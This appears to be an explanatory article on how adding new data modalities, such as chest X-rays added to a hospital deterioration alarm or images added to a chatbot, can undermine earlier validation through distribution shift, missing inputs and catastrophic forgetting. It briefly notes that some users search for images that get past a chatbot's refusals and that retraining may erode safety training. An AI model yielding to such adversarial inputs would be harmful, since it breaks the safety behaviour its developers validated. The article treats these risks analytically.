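# Keeping deployed AI models aligned when new data modalities are added

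## What it means to add a new kind of data to a deployed model

A deployed AI model is one that people already use, such as a chatbot or a program that scores hospital patients for risk. Before release, its developers test it on certain kinds of data, and those tests are the main reason to trust it. Each kind of data, such as text, images, sound, vital signs or gene sequences, is called a modality. Models often gain modalities after release. For example, a chatbot that took only text starts to accept photographs, or a medical model built on laboratory results starts to receive scans. For a model already in use, staying aligned through such a change means continuing to do what its developers trained or validated it to do, within stated limits of performance and safety.

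The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, describes a typical hospital alarm in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). Software in an intensive care unit takes the electrocardiogram, blood pressure and blood oxygen from a patient monitor, and an alarm sounds when an AI model detects patterns that occur when a patient becomes unstable. Suppose the manufacturer has validated this alarm, meaning that testing has shown the model meets its requirements for a stated use, population and set of inputs. The requirement might be to catch nine in ten deteriorating patients without too many false alarms. Two years later, in a step beyond FDA's example, the manufacturer adds chest X-rays because failing lungs are a common cause of deterioration. The old tests contained no X-rays, so the validation results apply only to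 the model that received vital signs alone.

Not every patient would have an X-ray, either. *Comparison of Deep Learning Approaches Using Chest Radiographs for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* (Rahman, Gao and colleagues, 2025) started from eCART, an FDA-cleared warning score that combines demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. Of 92,845 admissions with a raised score, 21,817, a little under a quarter, had a chest X-ray from the previous 48 hours. Doctors tend to order X-rays when a patient's breathing worries them, so these admissions are unlikely to be a random sample. Adding more modalities leaves more gaps. *MoE-Health* (2025) found complete data for only 37.4% of admissions in MIMIC-IV, a hospital dataset that combines records, notes and X-rays.

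A model's input distribution is how often each possible input, or combination of inputs, reaches it. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was tested on and the data it now receives. Shifts happen even without a new modality. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers a Google system that did well on 115,973 stored mammograms from five British screening services. When the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, the incoming data differed enough that they needed to recalibrate the system's decision threshold.

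*Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration* (Mu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2022) describes a real case close to the alarm story. The researchers started with two existing risk scores: the Epic Deterioration Index, which at least 100 US hospital systems use, and MCURES, a local score from the University of Michigan. They left both scores unchanged, trained a separate model on chest X-rays, and then trained a tiny network to combine the image model's output with the old score, the time since the X-ray and the time since admission. They tested the combined model on 500 hospital stays of patients with COVID-19, and it was much better than the old scores at finding patients who could safely leave. With the threshold set so that 95% of the patients labelled low-risk stayed stable, the share of patients who got that label rose from 1.6% to 11.1%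 for MCURES.

The alarm is meant to catch patients who are about to get worse, and the X-rays helped little with that. The usual measure is the probability that a model ranks a patient who deteriorates above one who does not. It rose from 0.800 to 0.806 for MCURES and from 0.631 to 0.659 for the Epic index, with overlapping confidence intervals. The results come from one hospital and a small test set, but they suggest that a new modality can be worth adding for one use of a model even if it is nearly useless for another.

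Adding a new kind of data can also make a model worse, depending on how developers feed it in. Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, added doctors' and nurses' notes to a model that predicts deterioration in hospital ward patients, and tried five ways of turning the notes into numbers. The model without notes scored 0.199 on a measure of how well a model finds rare events without many false alarms. The versions with notes scored between 0.158 and 0.208, and three of the five did worse than the model without notes.

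### New source, new field, new modality

"We added new data" can describe three different changes. A new source supplies a kind of data the model already takes, but from a device, site or supplier that wasn't included in the tests. For the alarm, that could be another maker's bedside monitor. A new field adds an entry, such as the patient's age, to a familiar kind of record. A new modality is a different kind of data, such as the X-ray.

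FDA's 2019 discussion paper *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* draws part of this distinction. It distinguishes between supporting CT scanners from additional manufacturers and adding blood-oxygen readings to a program that diagnoses an irregular heartbeat from heart rate. The 2024 guidance (there is now an FDA edition of August 2025) also distinguishes new sources of input from new types, and gives age as an example of a new type. Neither document distinguishes new fields from new modalities, and the boundary is unclear because a new signal such as blood oxygen is still a vital sign, like heart rate.

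File format is a poor guide to whether data counts as a new kind. In another of FDA's examples, a manufacturer has validated skin-lesion software with one camera and has an authorised plan to extend it to smartphones whose cameras meet set specifications. Adding a thermographic camera falls outside that plan and needs a new submission. Both types of camera produce images, but a thermographic camera records heat instead of visible light.

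The risk is usually lowest for a new source, higher for a new field, and highest for a new modality. With a new source, the developer can leave the model's weights (the numbers set in training that determine its output) unchanged and can often compare the old and new devices directly. A new field normally requires some retraining, but the developer can still tabulate its values. Age, for example, has about a hundred, and it is easy to check accuracy for each decade. An X-ray shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels, the size Rahman and colleagues used, has 50,176 values, which is too many to tabulate, and some carry traces of the machine or hospital that have nothing to do with the patient. A new modality also adds new components and new ways for the inputs to contradict each other.

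But a new source alone can be dangerous. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI system on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three makers. The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the researchers flagged those scoring 23 or above. This caught 90.5% of cancers on the Siemens and GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machine, because scores there were far lower, with a median of 3 against 10 and 8 on the others. A separate threshold for the Philips machine raised the figure only to 77.1%. Radiologists working without AI had caught 94.3% of the cancers on that machine, so the images were readable enough. The Philips figures are imprecise because they are based on only 35 cancers. Still, the system's licence covered all three machines, and the screening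 programme had not known that the scores differed. Ultrasound models have the same weakness. *Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* reports that models trained on one vendor's images often perform much worse on another's.

So the order is a rule of thumb about how much there is to check, and the check is still needed for a new scanner.

### Three ways of adding a modality

Developers can train an encoder for the new data and connect it to the existing model, retrain the whole model on old and new data together, or convert the new data to text and leave the model unchanged. Which of the old tests are still valid depends largely on the method they choose.

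**Connecting an encoder.** An encoder is a network that turns raw data, such as pixels, into vectors (lists of numbers). Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an image encoder with about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion. They trained only a connector between the two, of 50 million parameters. The encoder *E* cuts an image *x* into patches and produces one vector per patch. The connector *P* maps each vector into the space in which the language model represents words. The language model *f* then receives those vectors, followed by the embedded words of the question *q*, and produces an answer *a*:

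p(a | x, q) = f(a | [P(E(x)); emb(q)])

The semicolon joins the two sequences end to end. No weight inside *f* changes, so the model computes exactly what it did before when given only text, and the old text-only test results still hold.

The model's early layers operate on image vectors quite unlike the ones they receive from text. Lee and colleagues compared the average image vector with the average text vector by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.02 at the model's input and reached 0.91 only by layer 77.

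The connector gave the model new abilities. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions with pictures, accuracy was 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them. But on a task about how reflective different surfaces are, supplying the image cut accuracy by 14.1 points. When questions came with several images, 44.5% of responses contained no usable answer, compared with 1.7% for the same questions without images. An early stage of connector training also suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers had to train the connector further to restore it. The language model's weights were frozen throughout, so freezing them guarantees unchanged behavior only on the old inputs.

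Mu and colleagues' X-ray system belongs to this family. It keeps the old risk score unchanged, but the small combining network now makes the final prediction. The hospital would therefore have to reset any alarm threshold based on the old score.

**Retraining the whole model** can change every weight, and so can change the output even for a patient who has no X-ray or a user who never sends a picture. Earlier test results can't be assumed to still hold. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, asks developers who refine a model to repeat all the tests they ran before deployment.

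Developers accept that drawback because they expect a better model, but the evidence that they get one is mixed. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, added 3D objects to language models of 4 to 9 billion parameters. Training only the connector did about as well as also adjusting the language model through small add-on matrices, a partial form of retraining. The partial retraining also somewhat weakened the models' existing abilities in language, vision and spatial reasoning, a mild case of catastrophic forgetting. In contrast, *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026), on a model that turns text, images and sound into vectors, reports that freezing a text-only model seems to limit how well it handles other modalities, and that training the image encoder as well greatly improved results. Both findings could be right, because the tasks differ and Iskandar and colleagues gave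 each run 16 hours on a single GPU, which may be too little for slower joint training to show its full benefit.

**Converting to text.** In *Be My Eyes* (2025), a small vision model describes an image to a large text-only model, which can ask follow-up questions. The large model's weights and input format stay the same, but its input distribution changes because it now receives machine-written descriptions, including wrong ones. Such descriptions can still be good enough to work with. In *Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), a text-only model answered over 75% of visual reasoning questions correctly from captions written by stronger vision models.

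For pictures of text, converting the image to text may even work better than giving the model the image directly. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) presented the same problems as text and as images of that text, and every model tested did worse on the images. But the models could copy the text out of the image and reason well from the copy. An X-ray can't be transcribed that faithfully, so the text model misses whatever the description leaves out, unless its queries happen to cover it.

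Converting new data into a type the model already accepts in effect makes the change smaller. For a language model, the photograph becomes a new source of text. For the hospital alarm, which takes numbers, a separate program could reduce each X-ray to one figure for fluid in the lungs, which would become a new field. This makes the main model easier to test, but the developer must also validate the converter, because its mistakes reach the main model looking like ordinary data.

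### Two meanings of "alignment"

"Alignment" has a second sense in the technical literature. *Foundations and Trends in Multimodal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, lists alignment among the field's core challenges, where it means finding connections between modalities, such as which gesture goes with which spoken word. *A Vision for Multisensory Intelligence* (2026) uses the word the same way. A common version trains a model to give an image and its description similar internal representations. "Cross-modal matching" is a less misleading name for this, because a model can match pictures to captions very well and still comply with a harmful request that arrives as a picture.

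Some researchers do see a link between matching representations and alignment with human values. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) covers both in one survey, and *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that humans and AI systems need shared concepts, across the senses, before it makes much sense to talk about shared values. That may be right, but even if matching is a precondition for good behaviour, finding it in a model is far from evidence that the model behaves well.

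Using "aligned" for both a diagnostic model that keeps its accuracy and a chatbot that keeps its refusals may stretch the word, but the two cases share a structure. Someone set a requirement, gathered evidence that the model met it on a certain set of inputs, and released the model based on that evidence. For the diagnostic model, the requirement is a detection rate. For the chatbot, it is the behaviour instilled by safety training, which teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and behave as intended. In both cases, a new modality adds inputs that the evidence did not cover, and it may also change the model.

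The two cases differ in what counts as failure. A hospital eventually learns whether a patient deteriorated, so it can check the alarm against what happened. Whether a chatbot should have refused a request is a judgement, and reasonable graders can disagree about it. An alarm misses a patient because it can't detect the problem, while a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon fails by using an ability it has. Better image understanding would therefore help the alarm but could make the chatbot's failure worse.

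Patients do not design their X-rays to avoid setting off an alarm, so a hospital can learn most of what it needs to know from an average over a representative sample of patients, provided it also checks the smaller groups. Some chatbot users deliberately search for a picture or recording that gets past the refusals, and once they find one they can send it as often as they like. A low average failure rate on ordinary images is therefore much weaker reassurance for a chatbot.

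## Why an earlier validation does not cover the new inputs

A validation result is an average over a particular set of inputs. For the hospital alarm, let x₁ be a patient's vital signs, y what later happened to the patient, and f the model. A loss function ℓ puts a cost on each prediction, for example 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The old test estimated the model's risk, meaning its expected loss:

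R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x₁), y)]

Once the manufacturer adds X-rays, x₂, the risk that matters is

R(g) = E[ℓ(g(x₁, x₂), y)]

The new model g is a different function, and its average covers combinations of vital signs and X-rays that are not in the old test set.

Statisticians distinguish several ways in which incoming data can differ from test data. Let p be the distribution of the test data and q the distribution of the incoming data, where x is the input and y is the outcome. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but a given input still carries the same risk, so q(x) ≠ p(x) while q(y | x) = p(y | x). This may happen when a ward starts to admit older patients. Under label shift, an outcome becomes more or less common but patients with that outcome look as they did before, so q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x | y) = p(x | y). A bad flu season might cause this. Under concept shift, the same input carries a different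 risk, so q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x). For example, a new drug could make a once-alarming blood pressure fairly harmless.

These definitions all assume that x is the same kind of input before and after the change. Adding a modality changes what kind of input x is, which also rules out the usual fix.

### Why reweighting the old results fails

The usual repair for covariate shift is to give some test cases more weight than others. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) illustrates it with a survey that reached too few people from the edge of town, so that each of their answers should count for more. The correct weight is the ratio of the two distributions:

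E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)] = E_p[(q(x) / p(x)) · ℓ(f(x), y)]

Reweighting adjusts old test results to a new population by multiplying each result by q(x)/p(x), where p(x) is how common input x was in the test set and q(x) is how common it is now. If patients over 80 made up 10% of the test set and now make up 20% of the ward, each of their results counts double. This works only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is. The alarm's old records contain vital signs but no X-rays. Even if we treat each one as having a blank X-ray, p(x) is zero for every record with an actual X-ray, so there are no old results to reweight. Similarly, reweighting a chatbot's text conversations can't show how it handles photographs.

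Reweighting is fragile even when the ratio exists. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) gives examples where covariate shift holds and the old and new data look close by a standard measure, yet the best classifier for the old data fails completely on the new. It also describes two nearly identical cases, and reweighting works in only one of them.

The earlier validation may not cover even patients who never get an X-ray, although their inputs, vital signs plus a blank, look the same as the old records. *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) shows that the problem reduces to ordinary covariate shift if the model knows which inputs are missing and the gaps are random or depend only on data that is always present. The alarm would meet the second condition if doctors chose whom to X-ray from the vital signs alone, but they also look at the patient.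 In the old data everyone had a blank, including patients whose doctors had ordered an X-ray that the model never received. After the change, a blank means that no doctor ordered one recently. The same vital signs with a blank therefore probably carry a lower risk than before, which is concept shift.

A hospital that kept its old X-rays can add them to past patients' records and test the model again, but only on patients who had an X-ray. Choi, Jeanselme and colleagues (2025) show in *ICYM2I* how misleading such complete records can be. In one of their simulations, the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two random bits is 1, so the second bit alone predicts nothing. They then deleted the second bit in 80% of cases where the first was 1, and in 20% of cases where it was 0. In most of the remaining records the first bit was 0, which makes the outcome equal to the second bit. On these records,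 a model given only the second bit had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.49 on the full data. Guessing scores 0.5 on AUROC, the ranking measure from the first section.

Their correction weights each complete record by one over its probability of being complete. If one in five patients of some kind gets an X-ray, each one who does counts as five patients. This brought the score back to 0.49. They also applied the correction to 98,397 heart patients, of whom 12.79% had an X-ray. In the uncorrected analysis, X-rays accounted for about 5% of the total information about structural heart disease that electrocardiograms did not supply; the corrected figure was 1.8%. The method works only if every kind of patient has some chance of an X-ray and the recorded data explain who gets one. Nobody can check the second condition from the data itself, so the 1.8% figure depends on assuming that it holds.

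### Why a model with more information can do worse

An ideal predictor can't lose anything by receiving more data. Any function of x₁ is also a function of (x₁, x₂) that happens to ignore x₂, so the best function of both is at least as good as the best function of one:

min_g E[ℓ(g(x₁, x₂), y)] ≤ min_f E[ℓ(f(x₁), y)]

*What Makes Multi-modal Learning Better than Single (Provably)* (2021) gives conditions under which a similar result holds for learned models. The analysis assumes perfect training, as Huang, Lin and colleagues noted in *Modality Competition* (2022). Actual training uses limited examples and often fails to find the function that ignores a useless or confusing input.

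Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, trained networks to recognise 400 human actions in video clips. Video frames alone gave 72.6% accuracy. Adding sound lowered this to 71.4%, and adding both sound and optical flow (a map of the motion between frames) lowered it to 70.0%. The joint networks usually did better than the video-only network on the training clips and worse on new ones because they overfit, learning patterns that held only in the training examples. The inputs also overfit at different speeds, with sound the worst, so one training schedule did not suit them all. When the researchers weighted each input's training signal by how well it generalised, the network with sound reached 75.8%, which showed that the sound was useful.

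Huang and colleagues explained part of this mathematically, for a simplified network with two inputs. Each input has its own encoder, the network adds their outputs, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce one shared error. They proved that the encoder whose random starting weights happen to suit its input learns that input, while the other may never learn its own properly, and they called this modality competition. In their experiment on classifying items from images and text, the image encoder taken from the joint network scored zero on classes such as "fabric", which an image-only network had partly learned.

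*Characterizing and overcoming the greedy nature of learning* (2022) measures the imbalance by the relative change in accuracy when a network gains one input on top of the other. If the change is large for one input and small for the other, the network relies more on the first.

The problem persists after several years of proposed fixes. According to *The Illusion of Balanced Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2026), joint training still gives most of the model's learning capacity to whichever input reduces the error fastest, and adjusting the training signals can't fully correct this. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) also reports that joint networks frequently do worse than their best single-input component.

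Adding inputs does not always improve a model's performance. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (Palo, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven ways of combining chest X-rays, electrocardiograms and laboratory results to detect an enlarged heart. Three of the eleven scored below a model that used X-rays alone (AUROC 0.713), and the worst scored 0.561. The two lowest scores came from published methods that the researchers had adapted to this data, so the adaptation may be partly responsible. On another task, predicting death within 48 hours from four inputs, all eleven outperformed the best single-input model.

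How much a new input helps seems to depend on how good the old input already is. *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026) found that, for lung and kidney cancer, scans and gene-activity data gave only limited and inconsistent gains over clinical data. When the researchers removed the cancer-staging variables from the clinical data, the other inputs partly made up for the loss.

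A new modality also brings new spurious cues, which are patterns that correlate with the outcome in the training data but have no stable link to it. If staff use a portable X-ray machine for patients who are too ill to move, a model can learn to recognise the machine instead of the lungs. In *Multimodal Routing for Interpretable, Robust, and Auditable Clinical Prediction*, Hooman, Larson and Wu (2026) looked for such reliance by training a model on laboratory data, notes and X-rays from intensive care stays, then hiding inputs without retraining it. They treated a large drop in performance as a sign of fragile and possibly unreliable reasoning. But performance can also drop because the hidden input holds real evidence that the others lack, and hiding an input can't show which explanation is correct. Either way, a test on vital signs alone can't reveal how heavily a model relies on notes or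 X-rays.

### When an input is missing

If any of k inputs can be absent, 2^k − 1 combinations have at least one input present, which is 7 for three inputs and 1,023 for ten. If vital signs always arrive and k other inputs are optional, there are 2^k combinations, because the vital signs can arrive alone. Each combination is in effect a separate prediction problem, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

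Palo and colleagues tested every combination of four inputs. In predicting death, a standard method that joins all inputs at an early stage scored 0.860 with all four and averaged 0.754 over the 14 incomplete combinations. Their own method, which trains on incomplete records and leaves missing inputs out of the calculation, fell less, from 0.869 to 0.798. It averaged 0.743 with only one input.

On the heart task, when only one input was available, the early-joining method scored slightly below a model built for that input alone (0.629 against 0.645 for electrocardiograms, and 0.701 against 0.713 for X-rays). The gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs, but they suggest that the alarm's old model may work better than the new one for a patient without an X-ray.

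A model with a missing input can do worse than a constant guess. The following example puts numbers to a general construction by Zhou and colleagues. Let input a be random with mean 0 and variance 1. Let b = −10a + noise, and let the outcome be y = 10a + b + noise, where each noise term also has variance 1. Given both inputs, the best prediction is 10a + b, with a mean squared error of 1. Substituting b into y cancels the a terms, so y is the sum of the two noise terms, and always guessing 0 gives an error of 2. If a is missing and the system records it as 0, the model predicts b, which contains a −10a term that is no longer cancelled, and the error rises to 101. Hospital data is unlikely to be this extreme, but the example shows that good accuracy on complete records does not limit the error on records with missing inputs.

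Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *MuteBench*, tested six models with missing inputs on nine medical and wearable-sensor datasets. On the hospital dataset MIMIC-IV, the score of the model that was best with complete data fell from 0.811 to 0.777 when they removed inputs at a rate of 20%, and to 0.736 at 50%. Missing inputs can also change which model is best. In activity recognition from wearable sensors, the model Maestro scored higher than the model CLIMB on complete data (0.956 to 0.942), but lower at the 50% rate (0.864 to 0.904). A developer who compared the two on complete records would have picked the wrong one for unreliable sensors.

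Filling the gap with generated data may not help. The same researchers used a generative model to reconstruct missing parts of heart recordings. This improved average scores when part of a channel was missing, but lowered them by 0.006 to 0.028 when a whole channel was absent, probably because the generator worked on each channel separately and so had no input for the missing one.

These figures may overstate the models' performance. Zheng and colleagues tested models that had trained on data with the same rate of gaps, and they removed inputs at random, whereas real gaps follow a pattern. In *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026), performance held up with up to 50% of the data missing at random, but only up to 30% when the chance of a gap depended on unrecorded facts. Rare combinations of inputs are also hard to test. *Pattern-Calibrated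 Multimodal Prediction under Blockwise Missingness* (2026) reports results separately by combination, which is good practice, but only for combinations with at least 20 test cases and at least one death.

### Sicker patients get more tests

Doctors order tests for a reason, so the existence of a test result is itself information about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with survival over three years. They compared the timing of the order with the test result for 174 tests, and the timing predicted survival better for 118 of them.

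The same pattern appears at other hospitals. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that surgical patients with life-threatening illness had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. Even a normal result can be a worse sign than no result. In *Prediction of 90-day mortality in older patients after discharge*, older people sent home from an emergency department who had no sodium test died at roughly a third of the rate of those with normal sodium.

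The pattern extends to whole modalities. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) compares patients in MIMIC-IV who had all four kinds of data with the rest. Patients with complete data were more likely to return to hospital within 30 days (20.7% against 13.3%) and to enter intensive care later (7.1% against 3.2%). Testing a model only on complete records therefore means testing it on sicker patients. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index*, which also ended up with a sicker group, states that its results do not validate the model for the patients it left out.

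A model can make good use of this information. Liang and colleagues' method, which among other things tells the model which inputs are present, raised AUROC for predicting readmission to 0.773, from 0.741 for the best earlier method. But the model now depends on doctors' habits. If the X-ray department is short of staff for a month, some very sick patients will have no X-ray, which the model has learned to associate with healthy patients. The new model can even change which data is collected. Choi and colleagues point out that showing a modality is useful encourages people to collect more of it, and the data then differs from the data behind the original finding.

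This example uses invented but plausible numbers for the alarm to show how these effects can combine. Of 1,000 patients, 100 deteriorate, and the old model catches 80 of them. X-rays exist for 300 patients, of whom 70 (23%) deteriorate, compared with 30 (4%) of the 700 without X-rays. The table assumes that the old model catches 80% of the patients who deteriorate in each group. The new model catches 63 of the 70 with X-rays and 15 of the 30 without.

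| Group | Patients | Deteriorate | Old model catches | New model catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With X-ray | 300 | 70 | 56 | 63 |
| Without X-ray | 700 | 30 | 24 | 15 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 78 |

On the whole ward, the new model catches two fewer deteriorating patients than the old one. It catches seven more among those with an X-ray but nine fewer among those without. A test on complete records would miss this loss. In that test, the new model would catch 90% of deteriorating patients, compared with the old figure of 80%. To match the old model on the whole ward, it would have to catch 17 of the 30 patients who deteriorate without an X-ray.

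The overall detection rate also depends on how often doctors order X-rays. If only 50 of the 100 deteriorating patients had an X-ray, and the model's detection rates stayed at 90% and 50%, it would catch 45 + 25 = 70 patients, with no change to its weights.

One remedy is to use the new model for patients with an X-ray and keep the old one for everyone else. If the old model caught 56 patients with an X-ray and 24 without, as the table assumes, the combination would catch 63 + 24 = 87. But that split is a guess, because the old validation established only the total of 80. If the old model had caught 63 patients with an X-ray and 17 without, the combination would catch 80, as many as before. The hospital would have to check which of the old test patients had an X-ray and count the two groups separately. It would also have to count false alarms, which the table leaves out.

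## How training on a new modality makes a model forget

Keeping the old alarm for patients without an X-ray, as in the last example, works only if the manufacturer still has that model unchanged. Many developers instead continue training their existing weights. The new version can then do worse on inputs that the old one handled well, even though those inputs haven't changed. This loss of earlier abilities through training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning means training a model on a sequence of tasks or datasets while trying to keep what it learned before.

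### How one update undoes another

The gradient of a loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A training step therefore moves the weights a small distance against the gradient, by −η·g_new, where g_new is the gradient on the new data and η is the step size. To a first approximation, the loss on the old data changes by

ΔL_old ≈ −η (g_old · g_new)

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If it is negative, the old loss rises. Take a model with two weights, with g_old = (2, 1), g_new = (−3, 2) and η = 0.01. The new loss falls by 0.01 × (9 + 4) = 0.13. The dot product is −6 + 2 = −4, so the old loss rises by 0.04. The first weight causes all of this rise. If the developer had frozen it and moved only the second, the new loss would have fallen by 0.04 and the old one by 0.02. But an ordinary training step uses only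 the new data, so it does nothing to prevent a negative dot product.

Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, tested the formula on five language models. They trained each model on questions it had answered wrongly, then retested it on questions it had answered correctly. They split the correctly answered questions with a negative dot product into thirds by strength of conflict. On a broad test of knowledge, the smallest Qwen model forgot 48.9% of the third with the strongest conflict and 1.4% of the third with the weakest. The contrast was similar in most of the 20 comparisons but nearly vanished in one. Typically, between half and three-quarters of the weights conflicted. When the researchers trained only the other weights, the models forgot almost nothing and learned at least as many new questions as when they trained all the weights. Finding the conflicting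 weights required gradients on all the correctly answered questions, which a developer may no longer have.

Those models learned new facts in text, while Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Adaptation Across Modalities*, studied how training in one modality damages another. They taught four models that both interpret and generate images to draw particular objects from a few photographs, then retested each model's ability to answer questions about images. Chameleon, which uses the same weights for both jobs, lost 3.6 percentage points. OmniDiffusion, which also shares its main network, lost 2.4. Janus-Pro, which has separate image encoders for the two jobs, lost almost nothing, and BAGEL, where the training changed only weights used for generation, lost nothing. This fits the formula, because the old task's gradient is zero for any weight that task doesn't use. The four models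 differ in other ways too, so weight sharing may not explain the whole pattern.

Chameleon's most recently acquired abilities declined the most. Fine-tuning had improved its scores on medical, satellite and driving images by about 45 points, and these scores later fell by 11.5 to 18.3 points. Scores on tasks with smaller gains hardly changed. Safety training also comes late in a model's development, so refusals may be at particular risk.

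### Measuring forgetting

Let a(i, j) be the accuracy on task j after training stage i. The table shows values from *Merge then Realign* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2025) for a language model with 8 billion parameters that was trained to answer questions about images, then video, then audio, with no protection against forgetting.

| After training on | Image questions | Video questions | Audio questions |
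|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 35.8% | – | – |
| Video | 17.2% | 55.5% | – |
| Audio | 30.3% | 29.2% | 59.0% |

The usual measure compares each earlier task with its best previous accuracy. In the version that Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuCME*, use, forgetting at stage t is

F_t = (1/(t − 1)) · Σ_{j<t} [max_{i<t} a(i, j) − a(t, j)]

and average forgetting over N stages is the mean of F_2 to F_N. After the video stage, image accuracy is 18.6 points below its peak, so F_2 = 18.6. After the audio stage, images are 5.5 points below their peak and video is 26.3 points below, so F_3 = 15.9. Average forgetting is (18.6 + 15.9)/2, or about 17 points.

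Image accuracy partly recovered during the audio stage, which contained no images. Similarly, Wang, Chen and colleagues found that Janus-Pro's score on a general image test collapsed after training on captions and later returned to near its peak. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) also reports that lost abilities can partly return at a later stage. Some apparent forgetting may therefore be a change in how the model answers, with the knowledge still there. But people who use a version released before the recovery would still get worse results, and a developer who measures only after the last stage would miss the temporary drop.

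The average also doesn't show which task the model forgot most. At the end, accuracy on video questions had fallen almost five times as much as accuracy on image questions. A low forgetting score can also mean that the model learned little, because a model that never changes forgets nothing. Reports of forgetting should therefore include accuracy on the new task.

### When the set of modalities changes

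Guo, Liu and colleagues distinguish forgetting over time from forgetting caused by a change in the set of modalities. If the manufacturer trains the alarm on vital signs from one ward and then on vital signs from another, the alarm may lose some of what it learned from the first ward over time. If the second ward also supplies X-rays, or lacks one of the vital signs, the change in inputs can cause further forgetting.

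The second kind can occur even if the task stays the same. In *Efficient Prompting for Continual Adaptation to Missing Modalities* (2025), Guo, Wang and colleagues trained models to recognise sentiment or emotion from audio, video and text. They changed only which of the three were missing, going through all seven possible combinations in turn. With ordinary training, forgetting reached 6.2 points on one dataset and 10.3 on another.

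The *NeuCME* researchers measure how much the inputs change between one task and the next. If M_i is the set of modalities in task i, the change is

1 − |M_i ∩ M_{i+1}| / |M_i ∪ M_{i+1}|

which is the share of all modalities in either task that the two tasks don't have in common. Adding X-rays to vital signs gives 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Replacing the X-rays with nurses' notes gives 1 − 1/3 = 0.67. The researchers averaged this over whole sequences of tasks and built a benchmark with six levels of change from four datasets, which cover images with text, everyday activities, emotion and sentiment. Every method they tested did worse as the level rose.

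Removing a modality can do more damage than adding one. On the activity dataset, which combines video with two motion sensors, an earlier method called AV-CIL averaged 82.7% when the inputs were added one by one and 34.9% when they were removed in reverse order. NeuCME, the researchers' own method, scored 84.0% when inputs were added and 84.5% when they were removed. NeuCME scored 70.2% when each task swapped one input for another, but that sequence began without video, so the task may have been harder. Another earlier method, SAMM, came within a percentage point of NeuCME in all three cases.

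NeuCME trains on every combination of the current inputs at each step. Without this, its accuracy on this dataset fell from 87.3% to 78.8%. With many inputs, there would be too many combinations to train on all of them.

### When a model comes to rely on different inputs

A model can keep its accuracy on complete records while the contribution of each input changes. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Modality Contribution Drift in Multimodal Continual Learning*, call this modality contribution drift and measure it by removing inputs. Let B(S) be the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer when it receives only the inputs in S. For vital signs v and an X-ray x, the contributions are

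C(v) = B(v) − B(∅)
C(x) = B(x) − B(∅)
C(v, x) = B(v, x) − B(v) − B(x) + B(∅)

The last is what the two inputs add in combination, and the three sum to B(v, x) − B(∅).

Suppose the alarm already takes both inputs, and for one deteriorating patient B is 0 with no input, 2 with vital signs alone, 1 with the X-ray alone and 3.5 with both. Vital signs contribute 2, the X-ray contributes 1, and combining them adds 0.5. After the manufacturer trains the alarm on nurses' notes, B is 0.5 with vital signs alone, 2.5 with the X-ray alone and still 3.5 with both, so the contributions become 0.5, 2.5 and 0.5. With both inputs, the alarm estimates this patient's risk at 97% before and after the update, so a test on complete records would show no forgetting. With vital signs alone, the estimated risk drops from 88% to 62%.

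The drift score adds the change in the total size of the contributions to the change in their proportions. Here the total is unchanged, and the score is 3.0 because two contributions each changed by 1.5. The researchers proved that the model keeps its old answer as long as the drift is smaller than the margin the model would have had without the drift.

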